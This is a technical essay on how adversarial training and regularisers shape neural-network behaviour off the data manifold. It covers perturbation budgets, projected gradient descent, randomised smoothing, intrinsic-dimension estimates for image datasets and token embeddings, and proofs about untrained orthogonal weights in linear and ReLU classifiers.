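# Adversarial training, regularisation and model behaviour off the data manifold

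## The data manifold and the training methods in question

A neural network that classifies images is a function that takes pixel values and returns a probability for each possible label. Training adjusts the network's internal numbers, called weights, until the function gives the right answers on a set of examples. But the function also has a value for every other possible input, the vast majority of which look nothing like the training examples, and ordinary training does little to constrain those values directly. Adversarial training and regularisation are two families of methods that constrain the function further. Adversarial training adds worst-case altered copies of the examples, while regularisation favours simpler or smoother functions. Developers use both partly because they hope the model will behave sensibly on inputs outside its training data.

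### Images as points in a space

A colour image 32 pixels wide and 32 pixels high has three colour values per pixel, so 3,072 numbers describe it, and we can treat it as a single point in a space with 3,072 coordinates. Each coordinate has 256 possible levels, so the space holds about $10^{7400}$ images, as Torralba, Fergus and Freeman calculate in *80 million tiny images*. By comparison, they estimate that a person sees about $10^{11}$ frames in a hundred years.

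Nearly all of those $10^{7400}$ images look like the static on an untuned television. Nearby parts of a photograph tend to look alike because the surfaces of objects vary slowly, as Gerhard, Wichmann and Bethge (2013) explain in *How Sensitive Is the Human Visual System to the Local Statistics*. They add that white noise would be a common sight in a universe where every point in space were independent of all the others. Drawing each of the 3,072 numbers at random makes neighbouring pixels independent in this way. For the result to look like a photograph, thousands of pairs of nearby values would have to roughly match at once, which in practice never happens.

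Natural images are also connected to each other by small changes. If you photograph a face, then turn the head by one degree or move the lamp a little, the new photograph is very close to the first. Any natural image can therefore be changed in some directions and remain a natural image. The manifold hypothesis is that natural data lie on or near a surface formed in this way, called the data manifold, which has far fewer dimensions than the space around it. The surface is curved, since the straight line between two photographs passes through their pixel-by-pixel average, which usually looks like a double exposure. *Mathematical Foundations of Geometric Deep Learning* (2025) describes such straight-line mixtures of images as generally noisy or implausible. Machine-learning researchers use the word "manifold" more loosely than it is used in geometry. They apply it to sets whose dimension varies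 from one point to another, as *Adversarial Examples* (2018) points out.

The geometry is easiest to see in an artificial dataset where everything is known. Koulakis and Seibold (2026), in *The Data Manifold under the Microscope*, use dSprites, a collection of 64 by 64 greyscale images, each showing a square, an ellipse or a heart. Within one shape only four things vary: size, orientation, horizontal position and vertical position. The intrinsic dimension, meaning the number of independent directions in which one can move while staying on the manifold, is therefore 4. The space has 64 × 64 = 4,096 coordinates. The codimension is the difference between the two, 4,092, and it counts the independent directions that leave the manifold. (For real photographs nobody can read the intrinsic dimension off a list of factors, so researchers have to estimate it.)

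Now pick one heart image and make it very slightly larger. Every pixel changes by some amount, mostly zero, and the list of 4,096 changes is a direction in the space. Doing the same for orientation and the two positions gives three more directions. Together the four span the tangent space, the flat approximation to the manifold at that image. A direction perpendicular to all four is orthogonal to the manifold. Any change $v$ to the image splits in exactly one way into a tangent part and an orthogonal part,

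$$v = v_{\parallel} + v_{\perp},$$

a decomposition that Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis (2025) use in *Staying on the Manifold*. An on-manifold perturbation is a change that keeps the input on the manifold, and an off-manifold perturbation is a small change in an orthogonal direction. Because the manifold curves, even a tangent step drifts off it if the step is long enough, so a true on-manifold perturbation has to follow the curve.

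### Three senses of "off the manifold"

Researchers use the phrase "off the manifold" for three quite different situations.

Being off the manifold can mean being a small orthogonal step away from it. An example is the heart image with one background pixel, far from the heart, brightened by a barely visible amount. No small change of size, orientation or position alters that pixel, so the change is exactly orthogonal to the manifold. The image still looks like a heart.

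A point off the data manifold can also be far from the data, like an image in which every pixel value is random. It resembles no natural example and usually has no correct label.

"Off the manifold" can also describe a natural shift, a difference between training and deployment inputs that arises without anyone altering the inputs. Suppose a developer trains an animal classifier on photographs from one forest and a user runs it in another, with a different camera. The new photographs may lie off the manifold of the training data but still on the wider manifold of natural photographs, so whether they count as "off" depends on which manifold one means.

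Evidence about one of these does not settle the others. The first two involve very different distances from the photographs. If the pixel values of the 32 by 32 images are scaled to run from 0 to 1, a typical random-noise image is at least about 16 units in straight-line distance from any given photograph, while a standard limit for "small" changes is 0.5. A network could be perfectly steady within 0.5 of every photograph and still do anything at a distance of 16. Natural shifts also differ from small steps, because a new camera can change every pixel by much more than the usual limit, but the changes are structured and not chosen by an adversary. Whether steadiness against small steps carries over to a new forest has to be tested, and the geometry alone gives no strong reason to expect it.

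These senses are easy to confuse. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) compared image classifiers to "a Potemkin village that works well on naturally occuring data" but fails at improbable points in the space. Random noise is also improbable, and so is the second forest relative to the training set. But they based the comparison only on results about tiny changes to ordinary examples.

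### Adversarial examples and the perturbation budget

*Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example" for an input that someone has changed slightly to make the model get it wrong. A person may be unable to tell an altered picture of a panda from the original, yet the network gives it another label.

The perturbation budget, written $\varepsilon$, is the largest change that an attack or a training method may make to an input. It only has meaning together with a norm, a way of measuring size. The two common norms are $L_\infty$, the largest change to any single coordinate, and $L_2$, ordinary straight-line length. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), who maintain the public leaderboard *RobustBench*, use $\varepsilon = 8/255$ in $L_\infty$ and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ in $L_2$ for CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32 by 32 colour images. The $L_\infty$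 budget lets an attacker move every colour value by up to 8 of its 255 steps. For the larger photographs of ImageNet, they use 4/255 in $L_\infty$. The budgets are meant to be small enough that the correct label never changes. Goodfellow and colleagues had a stricter rationale for a small $\varepsilon$. An 8-bit image discards all detail finer than 1/255 of the range, so a classifier has no good reason to respond to anything below that.

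Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018) put the same idea in terms of the manifold in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*. The points within $\varepsilon$ of the data manifold form a tube around it. The manifold may have only a few dimensions, but the tube has as many as the whole space. They define an adversarial example as any point in the tube around one class that the classifier assigns to a different class, and a robust classifier as one that classifies the entire tube correctly. Neither this definition nor the budget fixes the direction of the change, so it can move a point off the manifold, along it, or both.

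Nobody can check every point in the tube, so researchers usually measure robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under the strongest attack tried within the budget. Croce and colleagues stress that this figure is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the model misclassify more inputs.

### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the average loss small, where the loss $L(\theta, x, y)$ is a number measuring how badly the network does on input $x$ with correct label $y$. Adversarial training replaces each input with its worst permitted version. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) wrote this as a min-max problem in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. For a training set of $n$ examples it reads

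$$\min_{\theta}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\; \max_{\delta_i\in\mathcal{S}}\; L(\theta, x_i+\delta_i, y_i).$$

Here $x_i$ is the $i$-th input, $y_i$ is its label, $\delta_i$ is the change to that input, and $\mathcal{S}$ is the set of allowed changes, for instance all $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \varepsilon$. The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation trains the network against that attack. If the loss were small for every allowed change to an input, none of those changes could make the network misclassify it.

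Finding the exact inner maximum is generally out of reach for a deep network, so in practice a search stands in for it. The usual one is projected gradient descent, which works as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original input.
2. Compute how the loss changes with each input coordinate, and move every coordinate a small amount $\alpha$ in whichever direction raises the loss.
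3. If the result has left the allowed set, move it back to the nearest allowed point. Then return to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

In symbols, one round is

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+\mathcal{S}}\left(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y)\right),$$

where $\Pi$ stands for the move back into the allowed set. (The name says "descent" although the loss goes up, because the procedure descends on the negative of the loss.) The training algorithm then updates the weights on the altered input, with its original label, just as it would on an ordinary example. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier used a cheaper search with a single step of full size $\varepsilon$, the fast gradient sign method. Either way the network trains on the worst input that the search found, which need not be the worst that exists.

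Researchers can also apply the same scheme to a network's internal activations instead of its input, which is called latent adversarial training. This is useful for language models because their inputs are discrete pieces of text, which cannot be changed by arbitrarily small amounts.

### The regularisers

Weight decay is the oldest habit of the four methods in this group and probably the most widespread. It adds the sum of the squared weights to the loss,

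$$L + \lambda \sum_j w_j^2,$$

where $\lambda$ sets the strength. The name comes from what the penalty does if it acts alone, which is to shrink every weight a little at each training step, as the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains. Large modern networks usually have a "decoupled" version that shrinks the weights directly instead of going through the loss, according to *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (2026).

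A gradient penalty punishes sensitivity to the input. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Improving the Adversarial Robustness and Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, minimise

$$L + \lambda\,\|\nabla_x L\|_2^2,$$

so that a slight change to any input coordinate should barely move the loss. They trace the idea to a 1992 method by Drucker and Le Cun called double backpropagation. Other versions penalise the gradient of the network's output in place of the gradient of the loss.

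Training with noise means adding a fresh random vector $\epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)$ to each input and keeping the label. This is nearly equivalent to a gradient penalty when the noise is small, a result that *Adding noise to the input of a model* (2011) credits to Bishop in 1995. Jacobsen and colleagues go through the argument for squared-error loss by expanding the loss around the clean input. The first-order term averages to zero because the noise has mean zero. Once the network fits its training targets, the second-order term is proportional to $\sigma^2 \|\nabla_x f(x)\|^2$, where $f$ is the network's output. Noise therefore penalises the average effect of a random step, whereas adversarial training penalises the effect of the worst step available.

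Randomised smoothing changes how the model makes its predictions. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, take a classifier $f$ that copes well with noisy inputs and build a new one, $g$, that returns the label $f$ gives most often to noisy copies of the input:

$$g(x) = \arg\max_c\; \mathbb{P}\left(f(x+\epsilon) = c\right), \qquad \epsilon \sim \mathcal{N}(0,\sigma^2 I).$$

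Strictly speaking this is a wrapper around a trained model, though it belongs with the regularisers because it smooths the function. It also comes with a proof. If the top label has probability at least $p_A$ under the noise and every other label at most $p_B$, then $g$ gives the same answer everywhere within an $L_2$ distance of

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right),$$

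where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. With $\sigma = 0.5$, $p_A = 0.9$ and $p_B = 0.1$, for example, the guaranteed radius is about 0.64.

### Methods without a sense of direction

None of these formulas contains the data manifold. Weight decay does not involve the inputs. The gradient penalty adds up sensitivity over all coordinates, the noise has the same spread in every direction, and the region that Cohen and colleagues certify is a ball. Adversarial training with an $L_2$ budget also searches a ball. With an $L_\infty$ budget it searches a cube, which extends further towards its corners than towards its faces, but the cube's shape is the same around every image and does not depend on the data.

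It is possible to do otherwise. Jacobsen and colleagues also train with noise from which they have removed the orthogonal part, and they show that this penalises only the tangent part of the gradient. To do that they have to know the tangent space, or learn an approximation to it. *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) likewise describes variants of randomised smoothing that certify regions of other shapes. The standard methods do without any such knowledge, which makes them easy to apply to any dataset and hard to interpret afterwards. The squared gradient, for instance, splits into two parts,

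$$\|\nabla_x f\|^2 = \|\nabla_{\parallel} f\|^2 + \|\nabla_{\perp} f\|^2,$$

and the penalty applies equally to both. The network needs some sensitivity along the manifold in order to tell one class from another. How much a given method reduces the orthogonal part depends on the data, the architecture and the training algorithm as well as on the penalty, so someone has to prove it or measure it.

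The remaining questions are whether each of these interventions changes the model's behaviour off the manifold, in whichever of the three senses is at issue, and whether any such change affects its behaviour on the inputs it receives in deployment.

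## Measurements of the dimension of natural data

Researchers estimate the intrinsic dimension of photographs from a sample of images. One common method counts the directions in which the images vary a lot, and another uses the distances between neighbouring images. The two methods give quite different answers.

### Counting principal components

Principal component analysis (PCA) describes the data by a flat subspace. It works as follows:

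1. Subtract the average image from every image.
2. Find the direction along which the images vary most, which is the first principal component.
3. Among the directions perpendicular to all those found so far, find the one with the most variance. Repeat until the components span the whole space.
4. Add up the variances, starting from the largest, and count how many components it takes to reach a chosen share of the total, such as 90%.

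Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*, counted the principal components needed to hold 90% of the variance in a dataset. The count is 98 out of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 and 86 out of 784 for MNIST, a set of 28 by 28 greyscale images of handwritten digits.

These counts depend heavily on the threshold. At 95% they rise to 216 and 153. The participation ratio avoids the need for a threshold. If $\lambda_j$ is the variance along the $j$-th component, it equals

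$$\frac{\left(\sum_j \lambda_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \lambda_j^2},$$

which is 1 if a single direction holds all the variance and equals the number of coordinates if every direction holds the same amount. For the images of a single CIFAR-10 class, such as cats, it is only about 10, as Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) report in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

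### Comparing the distances to two neighbours

The volume of a ball of radius $r$ in $d$ dimensions is proportional to $r^d$. When $d$ is large, nearly all of that volume is close to the surface, so a point's nearest and second-nearest neighbours tend to be at almost the same distance. *Estimating the intrinsic dimension of datasets by a minimal neighborhood information* (Facco, d'Errico and colleagues, 2017) uses this effect in an estimator called TwoNN.

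For each data point they compute the ratio $\mu = r_2/r_1$, where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. Suppose the data have an even density around the point, at least as far out as the second neighbour. The nearest neighbour is then equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius $r_2$. The chance that it lies within $r_2/\mu$ of the centre is the ratio of two volumes, $\mu^{-d}$. The share of points whose ratio is at most $\mu$ is therefore

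$$F(\mu) = 1-\mu^{-d}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad -\log(1-F(\mu)) = d\,\log\mu.$$

The equation no longer depends on the density. If we plot its left side against $\log \mu$, the points should fall on a straight line through the origin with slope $d$.

Take five data points with ratios 1.1, 1.3, 1.6, 2.2 and 5.0. (The 1.1 might come from neighbours at distances 10 and 11.) One point in five has a ratio of at most 1.1, two in five have a ratio of at most 1.3, and so on:

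| $\mu$ | $F(\mu)$ | $\log\mu$ | $-\log(1-F(\mu))$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.22 |
| 1.3 | 0.4 | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| 1.6 | 0.6 | 0.47 | 0.92 |
| 2.2 | 0.8 | 0.79 | 1.61 |

The largest ratio has $F = 1$, which would require the logarithm of zero, so we drop it. Facco and colleagues routinely drop the top 10% of ratios because extreme values make the fit unstable. The best-fitting line through the origin has a slope of about 2.0, so these points look like a sample from a surface.

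Real estimates need far more than five points. Facco and colleagues estimated a dimension of 2.01 from 2,500 points on a Swiss roll, a flat sheet rolled up in three-dimensional space. Estimation gets harder in higher dimensions because the distributions of ratios for different dimensions become very similar. Half of all ratios are below 1.035 at $d = 20$, and half are below 1.028 at $d = 25$.

### Figures for image datasets

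In *The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning*, Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) used an older method related to TwoNN that uses $k$ neighbours instead of two. It averages the logarithm of the ratio of the $k$-th neighbour's distance to each nearer neighbour's distance, then takes the reciprocal of that average as the estimate. The table lists their results beside the PCA counts.

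| Dataset | Values per image | Components for 90% of variance | Neighbour estimate, $k=3$ | $k=5$ | $k=10$ | $k=20$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 86 | 7 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 98 | 13 | 21 | 25 | 26 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | – | 26 | 38 | 43 | 43 |

Curvature explains much of the gap between 98 and 26. For example, images of a 64-pixel strip that is black except for one white pixel differ only in that pixel's position, so their intrinsic dimension is 1. But no two of these images share a white pixel, so they are all equally far apart, and PCA finds 63 directions with equal variance. It takes 57 of them to account for 90% of the variance. Moving an edge in a photograph has a similar effect, because a flat subspace needs extra dimensions to contain a curved manifold.

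A linear estimate of dimension can also be lower than a nonlinear one. For single CIFAR-10 classes, Salvatore and colleagues got about 20 from TwoNN and 10 from the participation ratio, which is a linear measure. Variance-based measures give little weight to directions in which the images differ only slightly, but TwoNN may still detect them.

### Few samples and noisy pixels

The nearest-neighbour estimates are probably too low, because TwoNN underestimates the true dimension unless the number of samples grows exponentially with it. Salvatore and colleagues therefore advise reading its results as lower bounds.

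Pope and colleagues checked how large the error can be by using pictures of basenji dogs generated with BigGAN, a network that turns 128 numbers into an image. Holding some of those numbers at zero caps the intrinsic dimension at the number left free. With 10,000 images and $k=5$, the estimate was about right for 8 free numbers (9.3) and 16 (15.7), but it was only 28.7 for 64 and 28.5 for all 128. They also added noise with 256 independent dimensions to CIFAR-10, which should have raised the dimension to at least 256, but the estimate at $k=5$ rose only from 21 to 28. I would therefore not read the estimate of 21 for the original CIFAR-10 as evidence against a true dimension in the hundreds.

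The estimators also disagree with each other. On CIFAR-10, four methods that Pope and colleagues tried gave dimensions of 7, 11, 21 and 96. The 11 came from TwoNN on the whole dataset, while Salvatore and colleagues got about 20 from TwoNN on one class at a time. A class cannot have a higher dimension than the whole dataset, so at least one of these two estimates is far off.

Comparisons between estimates may be unreliable too. In *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations*, Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove that a map cannot raise the dimension of data if it stretches distances by at most a fixed factor. Almost every standard neural network layer is such a map, yet TwoNN and similar estimators find that the dimension of the activations rises over the early layers of both vision and language models. The rise must reflect something other than dimension, and they suggest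 it is how evenly the variance spreads over linear directions.

Newer methods reduce the bias but do not remove the problem. Ong, Bobrowski and colleagues (2026), in *A Universal Nearest-Neighbor Estimator for Intrinsic Dimensionality*, prove that their estimator converges to the true dimension for a wide class of densities on smooth manifolds. For finite samples, however, they first have to calibrate it on artificial data. For most of their real datasets they calibrated it on dimensions from 10 to 40, which assumes that the true dimension is already roughly known. Binnie, Dłotko and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Dimension Estimation Methods*, found that settings tuned to benchmark datasets often overfit them.

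Noise, by contrast, raises the estimates. A camera sensor adds a little noise to every pixel, so photographs strictly speaking fill the whole space, and the manifold hypothesis can hold only in the sense that they lie near a surface. Facco and colleagues added slight noise in 20 directions to 50,000 points on a plane. In subsamples of about 1,000 points, neighbours are far apart compared with the noise, and the estimate is 2. With more points, neighbours are closer and the estimate rises. Collecting more data therefore corrects the low bias but also makes the estimate more sensitive to noise. In the tests of *A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025), noise made every estimator worse and larger samples did not help.

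Intrinsic dimension is always measured at some scale. For the image datasets, that scale is the distance between neighbouring photographs, which is usually much larger than a perturbation budget of 0.5.

### A formal test

Every method described so far returns a dimension estimate for any set of points, whether or not they come from a manifold. Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan (2013), in *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis*, test whether they do. Without limits on the manifold's shape, any finite data set would satisfy the hypothesis, because a curve with enough wiggles can pass through any finite set of points. They therefore require the manifold to have volume at most $V$ and reach at least $\tau$. The reach is the largest distance such that every point closer than this to the manifold has a unique nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, and tight bends or sheets that nearly touch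 make the reach small.

The user picks a dimension $d$, the limits $V$ and $\tau$, an error $\varepsilon$ (here a mean squared distance, not a perturbation budget) and a failure probability $\delta$. After scaling the data to fit in a ball of radius 1, the algorithm reports one of two statements:

- Some $d$-dimensional manifold with volume at most $CV$ and reach at least $\tau/C$ has a mean squared distance from the data of at most $C\varepsilon$.
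- No $d$-dimensional manifold with volume at most $V/C$ and reach at least $C\tau$ has a mean squared distance from the data of at most $\varepsilon/C$.

The constant $C$ depends only on $d$. At least one statement is always true, and in a grey zone both are, in which case either answer counts as correct. The algorithm is right with probability at least $1-\delta$. Up to constants, the number of samples it needs is

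$$n = \frac{N_p \ln^4(N_p/\varepsilon) + \ln(1/\delta)}{\varepsilon^2}, \qquad N_p = \frac{V}{\tau^d}\left(1+\left(\frac{\tau}{\varepsilon}\right)^{d/2}\right).$$

The number of pixels does not appear, so a high-resolution photograph is no harder to handle than a thumbnail with the same intrinsic dimension. But $d$ is in the exponent, so with $V=1$, $\tau=0.1$, $\varepsilon=0.01$ and $d=20$, $N_p$ is already about $10^{30}$, while CIFAR-10 has 60,000 images. The running time is also exponential in $n$. Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025), in *Token embeddings violate the manifold hypothesis*, add that the result cannot be used in practice because Fefferman and colleagues do not give the values of key constants. The result establishes that the hypothesis is testable in principle, but the evidence for it in images still comes from estimates of dimension.

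### Several manifolds instead of one

A single manifold has the same dimension everywhere, which seems unlikely for images, since a handwritten 8 can vary in more ways than a handwritten 1. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) proposes that images lie on a union of separate manifolds with different dimensions. The general idea is older. *Heuristic Framework for Multi-Scale Testing of the Multi-Manifold Hypothesis* (2018) credits Lerman and collaborators with noting that real data are more likely to fit a set of manifolds than a single one.

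To test whether the pieces are separate, Brown and colleagues used generative models that turn random noise into images through a continuous function. Such a function maps a connected region of noise to a connected set of images, so if the pieces are separate, a single model has to produce some images in the gaps. They compared one model for a whole dataset with a set of models, one per class, using the same amount of computation. On a standard measure of image quality where lower is better, the separate models improved the score from 19.1 to 13.5 on MNIST and from 146.7 to 133.3 on CIFAR-10. Splitting the data at random made both scores worse, so the extra parameters do not explain the gain. On CIFAR-100 the separate models did worse than the single model, which the researchers attributed to having too few images per class. The evidence is indirect, since a single class may also be easier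 to learn, and a thin bridge between two classes would produce much the same results as a gap.

Brown and colleagues then applied the same neighbour estimator as Pope and colleagues to each class separately. In every dataset except SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the estimates varied widely between classes, and by more than resampling the images could explain. Underestimation could distort the size of these differences, but it seems unlikely to have created all of them. Brown and colleagues tested only images, and they accept that classes match the separate pieces only approximately and that the dimension may vary within a piece. If they are right, the codimension also differs from one image to the next.

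### Text

Language models read text as tokens, words or parts of words from a fixed list. The first layer assigns each token a vector, called its embedding. Schulte and Rügamer point out that a finite set of points has dimension zero, so strictly speaking there is nothing to estimate. One can still ask whether the embeddings look like a sample from a smooth surface.

Robinson and colleagues tested whether token embeddings lie on a manifold in GPT-2, Llemma 7B, Mistral 7B and Pythia 6.9B. Around each token they counted how many other tokens lie within a distance $r$. On a manifold of dimension $d$ the count should grow like $r^d$, which gives a straight line of slope $d$ on logarithmic axes. A statistically significant change of slope at a distance below the assumed reach is evidence against a manifold. They also tested a looser model, the fibre bundle, in which the slope can fall but not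 rise as $r$ grows.

Statistical tests rejected the manifold hypothesis at 68 of GPT-2's 50,257 tokens, 33 of Llemma's 32,016, 40 of Mistral's 32,016 and 54 of Pythia's 50,254. In GPT-2, 12 tokens also violated the looser model at small distances and 7 did at larger ones. The counts were 1 and 2 for Mistral, 0 and 1 for Llemma, and 0 at both distances for Pythia. The rejections of the manifold hypothesis cover only about 0.1% of each model's tokens, and the significance threshold was also 0.1%, so without a correction for multiple testing, chance alone would produce similar counts. The smallest p-values, which according to the paper do account for multiple testing, lie between $5\times10^{-9}$ and $3\times10^{-7}$ and are much harder to attribute to chance. The estimated dimension also varies widely between tokens. In Mistral, the middle half of the small-distance estimates runs from 9 to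 220, which fits badly with any single manifold.

A rejection can mean that the surface has a sharp point or crossing, or that it is smooth but bends more tightly than the test allowed. Robinson and colleagues set this limit, called the reach, by inspecting plots for a random sample of tokens. The 99.9% of tokens that the test did not reject are not evidence for a manifold, because a failure to reject is uninformative. Robinson and colleagues predict that prompts containing the irregular tokens will get less stable answers. They support this with a theorem about generic transformers, but report no experiment on prompts.

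By 2026, researchers had not agreed on how to respond to the finding. *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers* (2026) accepts it and assumes only that small neighbourhoods of embeddings lie near a manifold or a small union of manifolds. *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026) still starts from the hypothesis that all the token embeddings lie on one smooth manifold.

### Thin data, unknown models

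We can show that image data are thin, meaning that they vary little in most directions, without knowing their exact dimension or assuming that they lie on a manifold. In CIFAR-10, 216 directions account for 95% of the variance, and the other 2,856 account for 5%. With pixel values scaled from 0 to 1, their standard deviation is roughly 0.25, so the total variance is about 190. Each of the 2,856 directions therefore has a variance of about 0.003 on average, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 0.06. An $L_2$ step of 0.5 along such a direction is eight or nine times as large as the images' typical variation along it.

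None of these measurements involves a classifier, so they cannot show how a classifier behaves after a step off the data manifold. If a network labels every photograph correctly, adding to its output a function that is zero on the photographs changes neither the dataset's dimension nor the network's accuracy, but it can completely change the network's answers everywhere else. The set of inputs that a network confidently assigns to one class can have a far higher dimension than the photographs of that class. Many functions fit the photographs, and which one a network computes depends on how developers train it.

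## Proofs about what training leaves undetermined

For very simple classifiers, we can work out exactly what gradient descent does in directions outside the span of the training data. A classifier with two weights is enough to show the main effect.

### A classifier with two weights

Take the linear classifier $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, which gives the label $+1$ where $f$ is positive and $-1$ where it is negative. The training set is the point $(1, 0)$ with label $+1$ and the point $(-1, 0)$ with label $-1$. The data lie on the horizontal axis, so the vertical direction leads off the manifold. Suppose the weights are currently $(2, 4)$, which classify both points correctly.

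For a linear classifier, the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights is a multiple of the input. Both inputs have a zero in the second coordinate, so the gradient for $w_2$ is zero at every step and $w_2$ keeps its initial value of 4.

This leftover weight tilts the boundary. The distance from a point to the line $f = 0$ is $|f(x)|/\|w\|$, which is $2/\sqrt{20} = 0.447$ for both training points. The boundary is 1 away along the data but only 0.5 away vertically. If $w_2$ were 0.4 instead, the classifier's outputs on the training data would be the same, but the shortest distance would be $2/\sqrt{4.16} = 0.981$ and the vertical distance would be 5.

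Weight decay makes this change. With penalty $\frac{1}{2}\lambda\|w\|^2$ and step size $\eta$, each training step multiplies $w_2$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\lambda = 0.01$, it takes about 2,300 steps to bring $w_2$ from 4 to 0.4. The penalty also pushes $w_1$ toward zero, but the loss pushes it away from zero. With the logistic loss $\log(1+e^{-yf(x)})$, averaged over the two points, $w_1$ settles near 3.4 while $w_2$ goes to zero.

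Adversarial training with an $L_2$ budget also shrinks $w_2$. The margin $y\,f(x)$ is positive when the label is right, and an attacker lowers it most by moving directly against the weights:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_2\le\varepsilon} y\,w\cdot(x+\delta) = y\,w\cdot x - \varepsilon\|w\|_2.$$

For both training points, the worst-case margin is $w_1 - \varepsilon\sqrt{w_1^2+w_2^2}$. $w_2$ appears only in the term the attacker subtracts, so shrinking it towards zero always lowers the loss. With $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and weights $(2, 4)$, the margin is $-0.24$ and the attack succeeds. With weights $(2, 0.4)$, it is $0.98$. An $L_\infty$ budget replaces $\|w\|_2$ with the sum of the absolute weights, which also pushes $w_2$ towards zero.

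A linear function has the same slope everywhere, so a correction learned within 0.5 of the data holds at any distance. In a neural network, the correction is not guaranteed to hold beyond 0.5.

### ReLU networks on a flat subspace

Melamed and colleagues prove similar results for a network with one hidden layer,

$$N(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} u_i \max(0,\, w_i\cdot x),$$

which has $d$ inputs and $m$ neurons. A neuron is active at $x$ if $w_i\cdot x \ge 0$. The entries of each $w_i$ start as random normal numbers with variance $1/d$. The output weights $u_i$ are $\pm 1/\sqrt{m}$ at random and never change, so gradient descent adjusts only the $w_i$. The data lie exactly on a linear subspace, with $\ell$ directions orthogonal to it.

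Every gradient for $w_i$ is again a multiple of a training input, or a sum of such multiples. The part of $w_i$ orthogonal to the subspace, written $\hat w_i$, therefore stays at its random starting value. Now take a point $x_0$ on the subspace where $k$ neurons are active. The orthogonal part of the network's gradient with respect to its input is the sum of $u_i\hat w_i$ over the active neurons. This sum has $\ell$ random coordinates, each with variance $k/(md)$, so its expected squared length is $k\ell/(md)$. The length of such a vector rarely strays far from its typical value. With probability at least $1-e^{-\ell/16}$,

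$$\left\|\nabla_{\perp} N(x_0)\right\| \ge \sqrt{\frac{k\ell}{2md}},$$

and with the same probability the gradient is at most twice this bound.

For an input the size of an MNIST digit, $d = 784$. If 700 directions are orthogonal to the data and half the neurons are active, the orthogonal gradient is between 0.47 and 0.94, with a typical value of 0.67. The chance that it falls below 0.47 is about $10^{-19}$.

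The danger of a slope of 0.67 depends on the size of the inputs and outputs. Outputs tend to stay modest because the gradient of the logistic loss decays exponentially as they grow. Suppose the output is 5 and each pixel value has a size of about 1, so the input has length $\sqrt{784} = 28$. By linear extrapolation, an orthogonal step of about 7.5, or a quarter of the input's length, brings the output to zero. An ImageNet image has 150,528 values, so its length is 388, but the step is still only about 7. The leftover weights therefore matter most for high-resolution inputs.

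Linear extrapolation does not prove that the label flips, since neurons switch on and off along the way. Melamed and colleagues prove it separately with a perturbation in the direction

$$z \;\propto \sum_{u_i<0}\hat w_i \;-\sum_{u_i>0}\hat w_i .$$

Adding $z$ raises the input of every neuron with a negative output weight and lowers the input of every neuron with a positive one, so a large enough step turns a positive output negative. Subtracting it does the reverse. The direction does not depend on $x_0$, so the perturbation is universal: one direction works for every point on the subspace, and only the length and sign differ. A sufficient length is

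$$\|z\| \le 8\sqrt2\;|N(x_0)|\;\frac{m}{k'}\sqrt{\frac{d}{\ell}},$$

where $k'$ is the number of active neurons whose output weight opposes the current label.

The proof works only if each neuron responds mainly to its own term in $z$. That response is about $\ell/d$, and the random overlap with all the other terms is about $\sqrt{\ell m}/d$. Melamed and colleagues therefore require

$$\ell \ge 32\,(m-1)\log(m^2 d).$$

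With $d=784$ and $\ell=700$, the width condition allows only three neurons. If one of the three is active and opposes the label, the bound on the length is about 36 times the output, so even an output of 1 allows a perturbation longer than the input. At ImageNet's resolution, the condition allows about 200 neurons. If a quarter of them are active and oppose the label, the bound for an output of 5 is about 226, against an input length of 388. Melamed and colleagues call the width condition a limitation of their proof technique. The theorem establishes that universal perturbations exist in high enough dimensions, but little follows from it about networks of ordinary width on small images.

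They also prove two upper bounds. If the first-layer weights start with standard deviation $\beta$ instead of $1/\sqrt d$, the orthogonal gradient is at most $\beta\sqrt{2k\ell/m}$. Choosing $\beta = 1/(d\sqrt2)$ keeps it below $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.036 in the 784-dimensional example. If training starts from the usual scale but uses weight decay for $T$ steps, the bound is

$$\left\|\nabla_{\perp} N(x_0)\right\| \le (1-\eta\lambda)^T\sqrt{\frac{2k\ell}{md}}.$$

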